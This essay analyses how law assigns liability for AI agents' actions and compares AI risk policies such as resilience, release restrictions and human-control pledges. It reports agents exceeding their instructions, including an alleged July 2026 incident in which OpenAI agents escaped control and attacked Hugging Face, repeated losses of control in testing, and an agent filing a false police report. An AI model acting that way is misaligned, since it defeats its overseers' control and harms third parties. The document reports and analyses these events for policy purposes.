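In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which updates the older approach for systems that a third party runs and the contracting parties can barely control. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer model law that should make it easier for Commonwealth countries to enact the UNCITRAL one.

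In its guide to the text, UNCITRAL (2025) still describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own. Unless the parties agree on another procedure, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The order is probably the hotel's, because the hotel chose what to buy and would have benefited from a good purchase, although the purchasing service controlled some of the settings. Other law governs any claim by the hotel against the service.

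Countries can add an optional article on unexpected actions. Under it, the supplier couldn't rely on the order if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hotel didn't expect it. The article would probably cover an order for 20,000 bottles from a hotel with one pool, but might not cover an order for 200.

This protection may also shrink as people learn more about AI agents. After the incidents of July 2026, a hotel would have trouble convincing a court that it could not have expected an agent to exceed its instructions. The publicity would also make suppliers more suspicious of odd orders, which would help the hotel with the other condition, but it needs to meet both.

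### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required passengers to apply before travelling, and it refused the refund. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

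Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. In the decision, which the lawyer Barry Sookman quotes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal described this as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". News reports often attribute that phrase to the airline. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission". It would have been odd even without the chatbot, since companies are routinely liable for what their employees tell customers. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

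Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. Air Canada apparently gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked or who had designed it. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether a company is liable when it has tested its chatbot carefully and can show that nobody could have predicted the error.

### California's AB 316

*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, cites the Air Canada case as an attempt to blame the AI. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that defence, but the bill's supporters wanted to rule it out before companies spent years testing it in court. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

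Under AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". UNCITRAL's model law similarly provides that using an automated system is not in itself an excuse for breaking the law. If the burned guest sued in California, the hotel, the purchasing service and the developer could not argue in their defense that the agent had acted on its own.

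The guest would still have to prove the rest of the case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The Senate clarified this point in September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

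So the purchasing service can't argue that the agent was to blame, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did. If the behaviour was truly surprising, this argument may protect the company almost as well as blaming the agent would have.

### Legal persons and inventors

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 also passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, so an AI system there can't become a defendant in its own right. A legal person can own property, make contracts and be sued. Corporations are legal persons even though they don't have minds, so these laws don't depend on whether AI has thick agency. They rule out the kind of legal personhood that James Evans and his co-authors suggested for AI agents.

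The strongest reason for the bans is that if the purchasing agent were a legal person with no assets, the guest could win a case against it and collect nothing. The committee's analysis of AB 316 quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warned that AI personhood could let the companies that profit from AI avoid paying for the harm it does. A legislature could require AI persons to carry insurance, but it could equally require the purchasing service to carry it, without creating a new kind of person. In 2025, Ohio legislators introduced a bill that would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient, though courts can decide who pays the guest without that declaration.

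The US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI as a tool when deciding who gets credit for an invention. Its November 2025 guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment used by human inventors. This replaced guidance from February 2024, which used a test for joint inventors to judge whether a person working with AI had contributed enough to count as an inventor. The office reasoned that a person working alone with AI has no joint inventor, because only people can be inventors. It now applies the ordinary test of conception, which is whether the person formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

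If a chemist asks an AI system for a gentler pool disinfectant, it might propose a compound that the chemist would never have thought of. The chemist had the goal, but it is unclear whether recognising a good answer counts as conceiving the compound. If nobody conceived it, it has no inventor and nobody can patent it. Contract law, by contrast, always attributes a machine's acts to a person, so people can be responsible for what their tools do without being entitled to credit for it.

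### Product liability in the European Union

The burned guest might have a stronger claim in Europe, because the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

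The guest would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one if the guest shows that it is likely.

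The purchasing service would count as the manufacturer of the software, and the developer as the manufacturer of a component, so both could be liable if a fault in the model made the service defective. They might answer that the chlorine was properly labelled and that software for ordering supplies isn't unsafe merely because it ordered the wrong ones. The guest could also sue the hotel, which did not make the software, under ordinary negligence law because its staff hadn't read the label. The hotel could not use the directive to recover the extra $1,600 it spent, because the directive compensates individuals for injuries and damage to private property or data, not businesses for bad purchases.

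A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence doesn't protect a company that failed to look for a defect it could have found. AI developers know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but not which instruction an agent will ignore next. Courts will have to decide whether that general knowledge is enough to rule out the defence.

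### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed a general approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If a chatbot generates a false claim that the politician committed a crime, Ayres and Balkin think the chatbot has no mind that could have known anything.

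Ayres and Balkin would judge an AI's behaviour by objective standards, as courts already do when they ask whether a driver took reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the AI would be responsible for meeting those standards. Ayres and Balkin use "agent" to mean something that acts on another's behalf, as an employee does. They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce the care someone owes to others.

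A careful human buyer would have seen "triple strength" on the label and asked the hotel before ordering. Under this approach, the hotel and the purchasing service have to meet the same standard when software does the buying. The developer would have to take reasonable care in training and testing the model. The proposal accepts the agent framing's point that AI can act in risky ways its users didn't choose, but like the tool framing, it holds people responsible for the results. It requires only thin agency, so a court could apply it without settling philosophical questions about agency.

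### What a company can foresee

None of the three companies foresaw that the agent would buy triple-strength chlorine. In American negligence law, however, a defendant can generally be liable if it could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if it couldn't have foreseen exactly how the harm happened. The result can depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. A company can easily foresee that an agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing, but it is much harder to foresee that a bulk discount will lead to a guest's burns.

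A well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand shows when it is careless to leave out a precaution. It is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the agent exceeds its budget in one of every 1,000 orders, by $1,600 on average. The expected loss is $1.60 per order. If the purchasing service could block such orders with a simple program that costs five cents per order, it is careless not to use one. The program doesn't need to predict why an agent might overspend.

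Dangerous substitutions are harder to catch. Suppose one order in 100,000 leads to an injury that costs $200,000, an expected loss of $2 per order. If the only reliable way to prevent these injuries is to pay a person $5 to check each order, then under the formula, the company doesn't have to do it. Over a million orders, about ten people will get hurt even though the company has taken reasonable care. The company could have predicted roughly how many injuries there would be, but not who would suffer them or how.

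Under negligence law, those ten people may have to bear their own losses. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, would make the company pay them $2 million in total. The company could recover that by charging $2 more per order, so the hotels that benefit from automatic purchasing would pay for its accidents. The company would also have a reason to look for a check that costs less than $2 per order.

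The companies in the chain can prevent different things. The developer can train the model to respect limits but doesn't know about the hotel's pool. The purchasing service can enforce a budget but may not know which chlorine is safe there. The hotel's staff can read a label but can't inspect the model. A court could divide the damages among the companies by their share of the fault, but it would need records of what the agent did and why, which the guest doesn't have.

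### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". The state still has to prove its allegations.

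The state also alleges that OpenAI's models behave unpredictably. This is compatible with its claim that the attack was foreseeable, because a company can know that some of its agents will probably break the rules without knowing which ones or how. The purchasing service was in a similar position. As evidence of what OpenAI knew, the state alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents.

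If a company's own warnings help prove that harm was foreseeable, other companies may publish fewer of them. But withholding warnings is risky too, because California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Because the problem is common, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But if the laboratories knew about the problem before July, that also supports the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack.

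The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total depends on what counts as one violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted once against both entities, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted one violation by each entity for each of a million misled users, they would come to $5 billion.

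Four advocacy groups brought a wider case under the same competition law that month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups allege, among other things, that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

California's case may clarify what an AI company should foresee, but it won't show how to divide responsibility among several companies, because OpenAI developed the model, ran the agents and set their task. The hotel's case is more typical of how businesses use AI.

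### Whether a person should always answer

If a person or company is always legally responsible for what a tool does, injured people have someone to sue, and the companies best able to make AI safer have a financial reason to do it. Courts can also decide cases without first settling whether an AI agent has intentions.

The main objection is that sometimes nobody could have foreseen or prevented what the agent did. Making someone pay can then look like punishment for bad luck, and the person who pays may be the one with the least control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little power over it. A hotel manager who clicks "approve" on 200 orders a day is in that position. So is the hotel if contract law makes it pay the supplier and its subscription terms prevent it from recovering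 the money.

This is a good objection to blaming people but a weaker one to making companies pay, because a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. Strict liability already allows this for defective products. Lawmakers could also stop deployers and developers from using contract terms to pass the whole loss to small customers. The tool rule is therefore more convincing when it places the cost on companies that can reduce the risk or spread it among many customers than when it holds the nearest person responsible.

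Even a well-designed liability rule gives too little incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy.

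## Managing AI risk: resilience, release restrictions and institutions

If an AI system could do more damage than its maker can pay for, liability won't give the maker enough reason to prevent it. Governments then need other policies, and supporters of different framings recommend different ones. Many people who expect AI to become a rival to humanity want to limit who can build or obtain the most powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposed that governments instead learn more about the risks, strengthen society's defences and avoid drastic restrictions. A year later they defended this policy against a sympathetic critic, and a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks then tested it.

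### Policy without agreed probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can find a compromise between the two views. A government might allow only a few closely watched companies to build advanced AI to guard against a superintelligence, or make AI widely available so that no person or company can misuse it to gain too much power. Each policy could worsen the danger that the other is meant to reduce.

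They also reject the usual method of multiplying the harm of each outcome by its probability. A policy that costs $10 billion and would prevent a $10 trillion disaster is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is more than one in 1,000. But estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has records of past catastrophes to base them on, as car insurers do for accidents. If the estimates run from one in ten to one in 100,000, the policy is worth the money at the high end of the range but not at the low end.

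Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, more observation is unlikely to settle whether a nuclear war will happen in the next decade. The possibility that research could rule out catastrophic misalignment is a good reason to do it, but doesn't justify expecting a reassuring result.

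They therefore want governments to pay for research on how criminals use AI, which is poorly understood, and to make companies report on how their AI is used and how it fails. In the meantime, they favour policies that do good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

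### What resilience includes

Resilience is society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, whatever its source. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records is more resilient to a cyberattack, whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the policies that would build resilience to AI into four groups.

| Aim | Examples | If AI became a superintelligent agent |
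|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build knowledge and expertise | Research funding, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still useful |
| Prepare specific defences | Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, AI for people who defend software | Still useful |
| Spread access and authority | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Could make the AI harder to control |

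They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They recommend pursuing the fourth cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Why they oppose nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means preventing harm by limiting who can get a dangerous capability. For AI, it includes export controls on chips, licences to build powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Rules that allowed only tool AI would need similar enforcement.

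Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier. If someone steals a model's weights or discovers a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails, and a government that relied on it may have no other defenses ready. Nonproliferation has worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. But the main techniques for building AI are public, and Narayanan and Kapoor think rivals can match the best models within months.

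Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation concentrates power. If only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on the same models and share their weaknesses. Computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many machines ran Windows. Only those companies' employees would have the deep access that some safety research needs. The companies might also give their models more autonomy and more access to private data in the name of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think this could help create the powerful AI that nonproliferation is supposed to prevent.

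These are strong objections to relying on restrictions alone, but weaker ones to a temporary restriction, which can give people time to prepare even if everyone expects it to fail eventually.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson largely accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs and growth. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) listed things that are normal for a new technology, including a race between attack and defence that ends in a new balance, as with locks and lockpicks. But he worried that AI, unlike cars, which also changed the world, might improve itself and rapidly develop dangerous abilities.

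Thompson argued that AI is abnormal because even its developers don't expect some of its dangers. He wrote that treating AI as abnormal compels a government to adopt "extraordinary regulations" that keep products off the market if they are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor quote both points in their reply, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026.

In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, even though a hospital may need years to change how it works. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares, rather than on slow adoption.

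Since Thompson had not defined extraordinary action, they proposed three marks of it:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before there is clear evidence of the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls on chips a modest intervention, and they think voluntary testing before release could help defenders prepare.

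They also gave examples of governments overreacting. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted the export of software for encryption, which later made online banking possible, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some.

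The encryption case shows that restrictions can block something valuable. But courts and the government later removed most of those restrictions, so the case is weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's other fear, that each restriction will lead to a stricter one. They ask where supporters of extraordinary measures would stop, and whether those supporters would ban open models or control where researchers can move. That is a fair question, but Thompson could also ask them which ability would be dangerous enough for them to accept a ban on releasing it, because their reply doesn't name one.

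### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A month before this exchange, Anthropic decided not to release a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement of 7 April, reported that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, which supports Thompson's point that dangerous abilities can emerge from training for something else.

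A more measured outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice.

Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It was using nonproliferation to support resilience. Anthropic expected other developers to match the model soon, as Narayanan and Kapoor would also have predicted.

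The first results, which Anthropic published on 22 May, showed that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Separately, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

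A simple model shows how a delayed release and faster repairs work together. If defenders get a head start of T months and need m months to fix half of the remaining flaws, the share still unfixed when attackers catch up is

2^(−T/m).

If defenders have a two-month head start and fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, 50% of the flaws remain when the head start ends. Doubling either the head start or the speed of repair reduces this to 25%, and doubling both reduces it to about 6%. A two-month head start is realistic, since Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

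Restricted access also favoured large organisations, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power would suggest. The first partners included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June. Everyone who uses the partners' software benefits when the partners repair it. But a school with an exposed old server still needs someone to fix it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for that kind of help.

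The US government's response was much less orderly. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that the White House set up a voluntary process in early June for companies to share models before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. The ban had all three marks of an extraordinary measure. Anthropic's decision in April was also precautionary, but no government had imposed it.

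Leicht and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that a government that hasn't hired experts and agreed on tests in advance may have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing, a point both sides could accept. They recommended starting with voluntary reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main source of AI expertise. They also warned that reviews before release miss dangers from models that companies use internally. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release.

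### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combined automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and it cost little to run.

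The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it saw. A password key left online might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent could find it in minutes. The NCSC's finding is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that resilience works against AI-assisted attacks. But organisations had received the same advice long before these attacks and hadn't followed it. In *Cyber chief*, the agency partly blamed "tech on the cheap". The finding therefore gives little reason to expect that organisations will pay for better defences.

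Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of organisations to act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. They think this partly explains why restrictions appeal to governments that are bad at ordinary policymaking.

The attackers' use of open models shows that keeping one company's best model private doesn't keep capable AI away from criminals. But it also gives people who want to restrict open models an example of the harm they had warned about.

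The attacks count more clearly against the idea that defenders have a lasting advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years, anyone can download them, and they have mainly helped defenders. The software used in the 2026 attacks also began as a tool for organisations to test their own security. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defences were not yet reliable enough. Defenders need more reliable agents because a hospital could lose a great deal if an agent crashed the wrong machine, while a criminal would lose little.

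In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI's ability to find software flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed. If Chismon is right, that balance has changed, at least temporarily, so temporary restrictions would be consistent with their position.

Attacks can increase quickly, as Japan's figures show. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate them from the rest or show how serious they were. If AI caused much of the increase, the figures support the concession that attackers don't wait for slow adoption, but they don't show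 whether restricting models would have helped.

The finding that attackers used only familiar weaknesses may not hold for long. On 1 December the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though its designers had not planted a flaw in it. Criminals with such models could exploit unknown flaws that nobody has fixed. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet, which can help against unknown flaws too.

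### Biological weapons and slower defences

Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider Mythos an easy case, because a company can often repair its software within weeks. But defences against a new pathogen, such as vaccines and stocks of protective equipment, can take years to prepare. By the formula above, if society needs five years to halve its vulnerability, a six-month head start leaves 93% of it in place.

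Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a bioterrorist needs more than knowledge. An attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make each step harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI, which is a good reason to begin at once. But a dangerous model could arrive before the defences are ready, and their answer doesn't cover what a government should do then. A restriction lasting a few months would achieve little in that case.

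### Institutions for a cultural technology

People who see AI as a cultural technology worry less about attackers than about who gains and loses from ordinary use. Earlier cultural and social technologies needed new institutions, such as copyright, professional editors and public libraries for print, and accounting standards and labour unions for markets. In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call for social scientists and computer scientists to work together to study AI's effects, and for political coordination like that of earlier stages of industrialisation.

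Chicago's grain trade shows what such coordination can achieve. In 1871 Illinois put state inspectors in charge of grading the city's grain. Farmers' grain was still graded, but the people who profited from the grades no longer controlled them. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court upheld the state's power to limit what elevator owners charged.

A similar problem could arise when an agency uses a language model to summarise public comments on a proposed rule. The summary may leave out a rare and unexpected point. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, whom Farrell and Shalizi cite, argues that such points account for much of the value of public comments. The agency could publish every comment, have staff read a random sample, and let people challenge the summary, all without taking a view on whether AI will become an agent.

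Farrell and Shalizi have doubts about replacing officials with AI, partly because competing aims are hard to weigh and partly because officials not only carry out orders but also adapt policies to local conditions that their leaders don't know about. They were replying to Dean Ball, who later helped to write the Trump administration's AI plan and had predicted that millions of AI agents would readily do whatever leaders ordered. Leaders can do terrible harm when they act on a false summary. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain on the basis of those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

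This programme deals with harms that neither resilience to attacks nor nonproliferation would prevent. For example, a summary can leave out a minority's complaint without anyone having attacked anything. But the programme offers little help to a company whose agents have just broken into another company's computers.

Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, instead consider agents that can carry out a task without supervision but still need people to assign their work. They worry that people will come to do nearly everything online through such agents, giving the companies that own them power over what people see and do. The companies could also become much richer. Americans earn over $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while five of the largest technology companies had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If agents diverted a sixth of those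 wages to the five companies, their revenue would double.

Like Farrell and Shalizi, Lazar and Cuéllar conclude that societies need to rebuild their institutions. But because they start from agents, they consider a remedy that wouldn't follow from the library comparison, a competitive market in which people can easily switch between companies' agents. They doubt such a market would last without deliberate support.

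### What both camps accept

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors. The essay lists measures that both groups support. They want developers of the most advanced AI to have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to test models during training as well as afterwards. They also want whistleblowers and outside safety researchers to have legal protection, and governments to hire people who can follow what the companies are doing.

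Both groups also agree that nobody has solved alignment. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They agree that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, although only *AI 2027* predicts that self-improvement will produce an intelligence explosion.

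They shared a prediction that AI would function mostly as a tool, unable to work autonomously for long periods, until it could do virtually everything people can. That looked doubtful eight months later, when OpenAI's agents pursued a goal for days. This doubt strengthens the case for the safeguards they had agreed on, because those don't depend on the prediction.

### Pledges of human control

By late 2026 political leaders were also calling for AI to stay under human control. In its account of the November meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written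 statement released after the talks included this. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

As a statement of fact, "AI is under human control" was false at OpenAI for several days in July. As a hope, it is a forecast that future controls will work better. When the leaders say "should" or "must", they are describing a duty to keep control, which people can accept without believing that they will manage it. The duty only makes sense if control could be lost. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay combines two of these meanings when it describes AI as a tool that we "can and should remain in control of". The July attacks are evidence only about whether we can remain in control.

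A duty also has to be specific enough that people can tell when someone has broken it. A duty to keep a person "involved" in each decision would be met by an officer who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets a day without examining them. The joint essay's rule against giving AI autonomous control of critical systems is easier to apply, because an inspector can check whether an AI system can launch a weapon on its own. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would include independent checks and disclosure of incidents, which could let countries verify that the pledge is being kept.

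### Irreversible harm and loss of control

Most forms of resilience are worth having under every framing. Offline hospital records are useful whether an attack comes from a criminal, a badly configured tool or an agent pursuing its own goal. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and wanted it to become central.

The agreement does not extend to the fourth group of policies, which includes releasing open models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a government that changes its mind can restrict only later models. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions prove wrong. By that standard, open release of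 the most capable models is hard to justify without strong evidence that they are safe.

Resilience also depends on people still being able to respond after something goes wrong. A bank can restore its accounts after a theft, but if AI systems had taken control of the institutions that organise a recovery, there might be nobody able to begin one. Someone who thinks this is a real possibility has a reason to accept large sacrifices to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far less likely, and they fear that powers created to prevent it would be hard to take back.

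In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed using such powers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. The plan has at least the first mark of an extraordinary measure, because it would restrict companies before a catastrophe had happened. It need not have the third, because legislatures could debate and ratify a treaty in the normal way.
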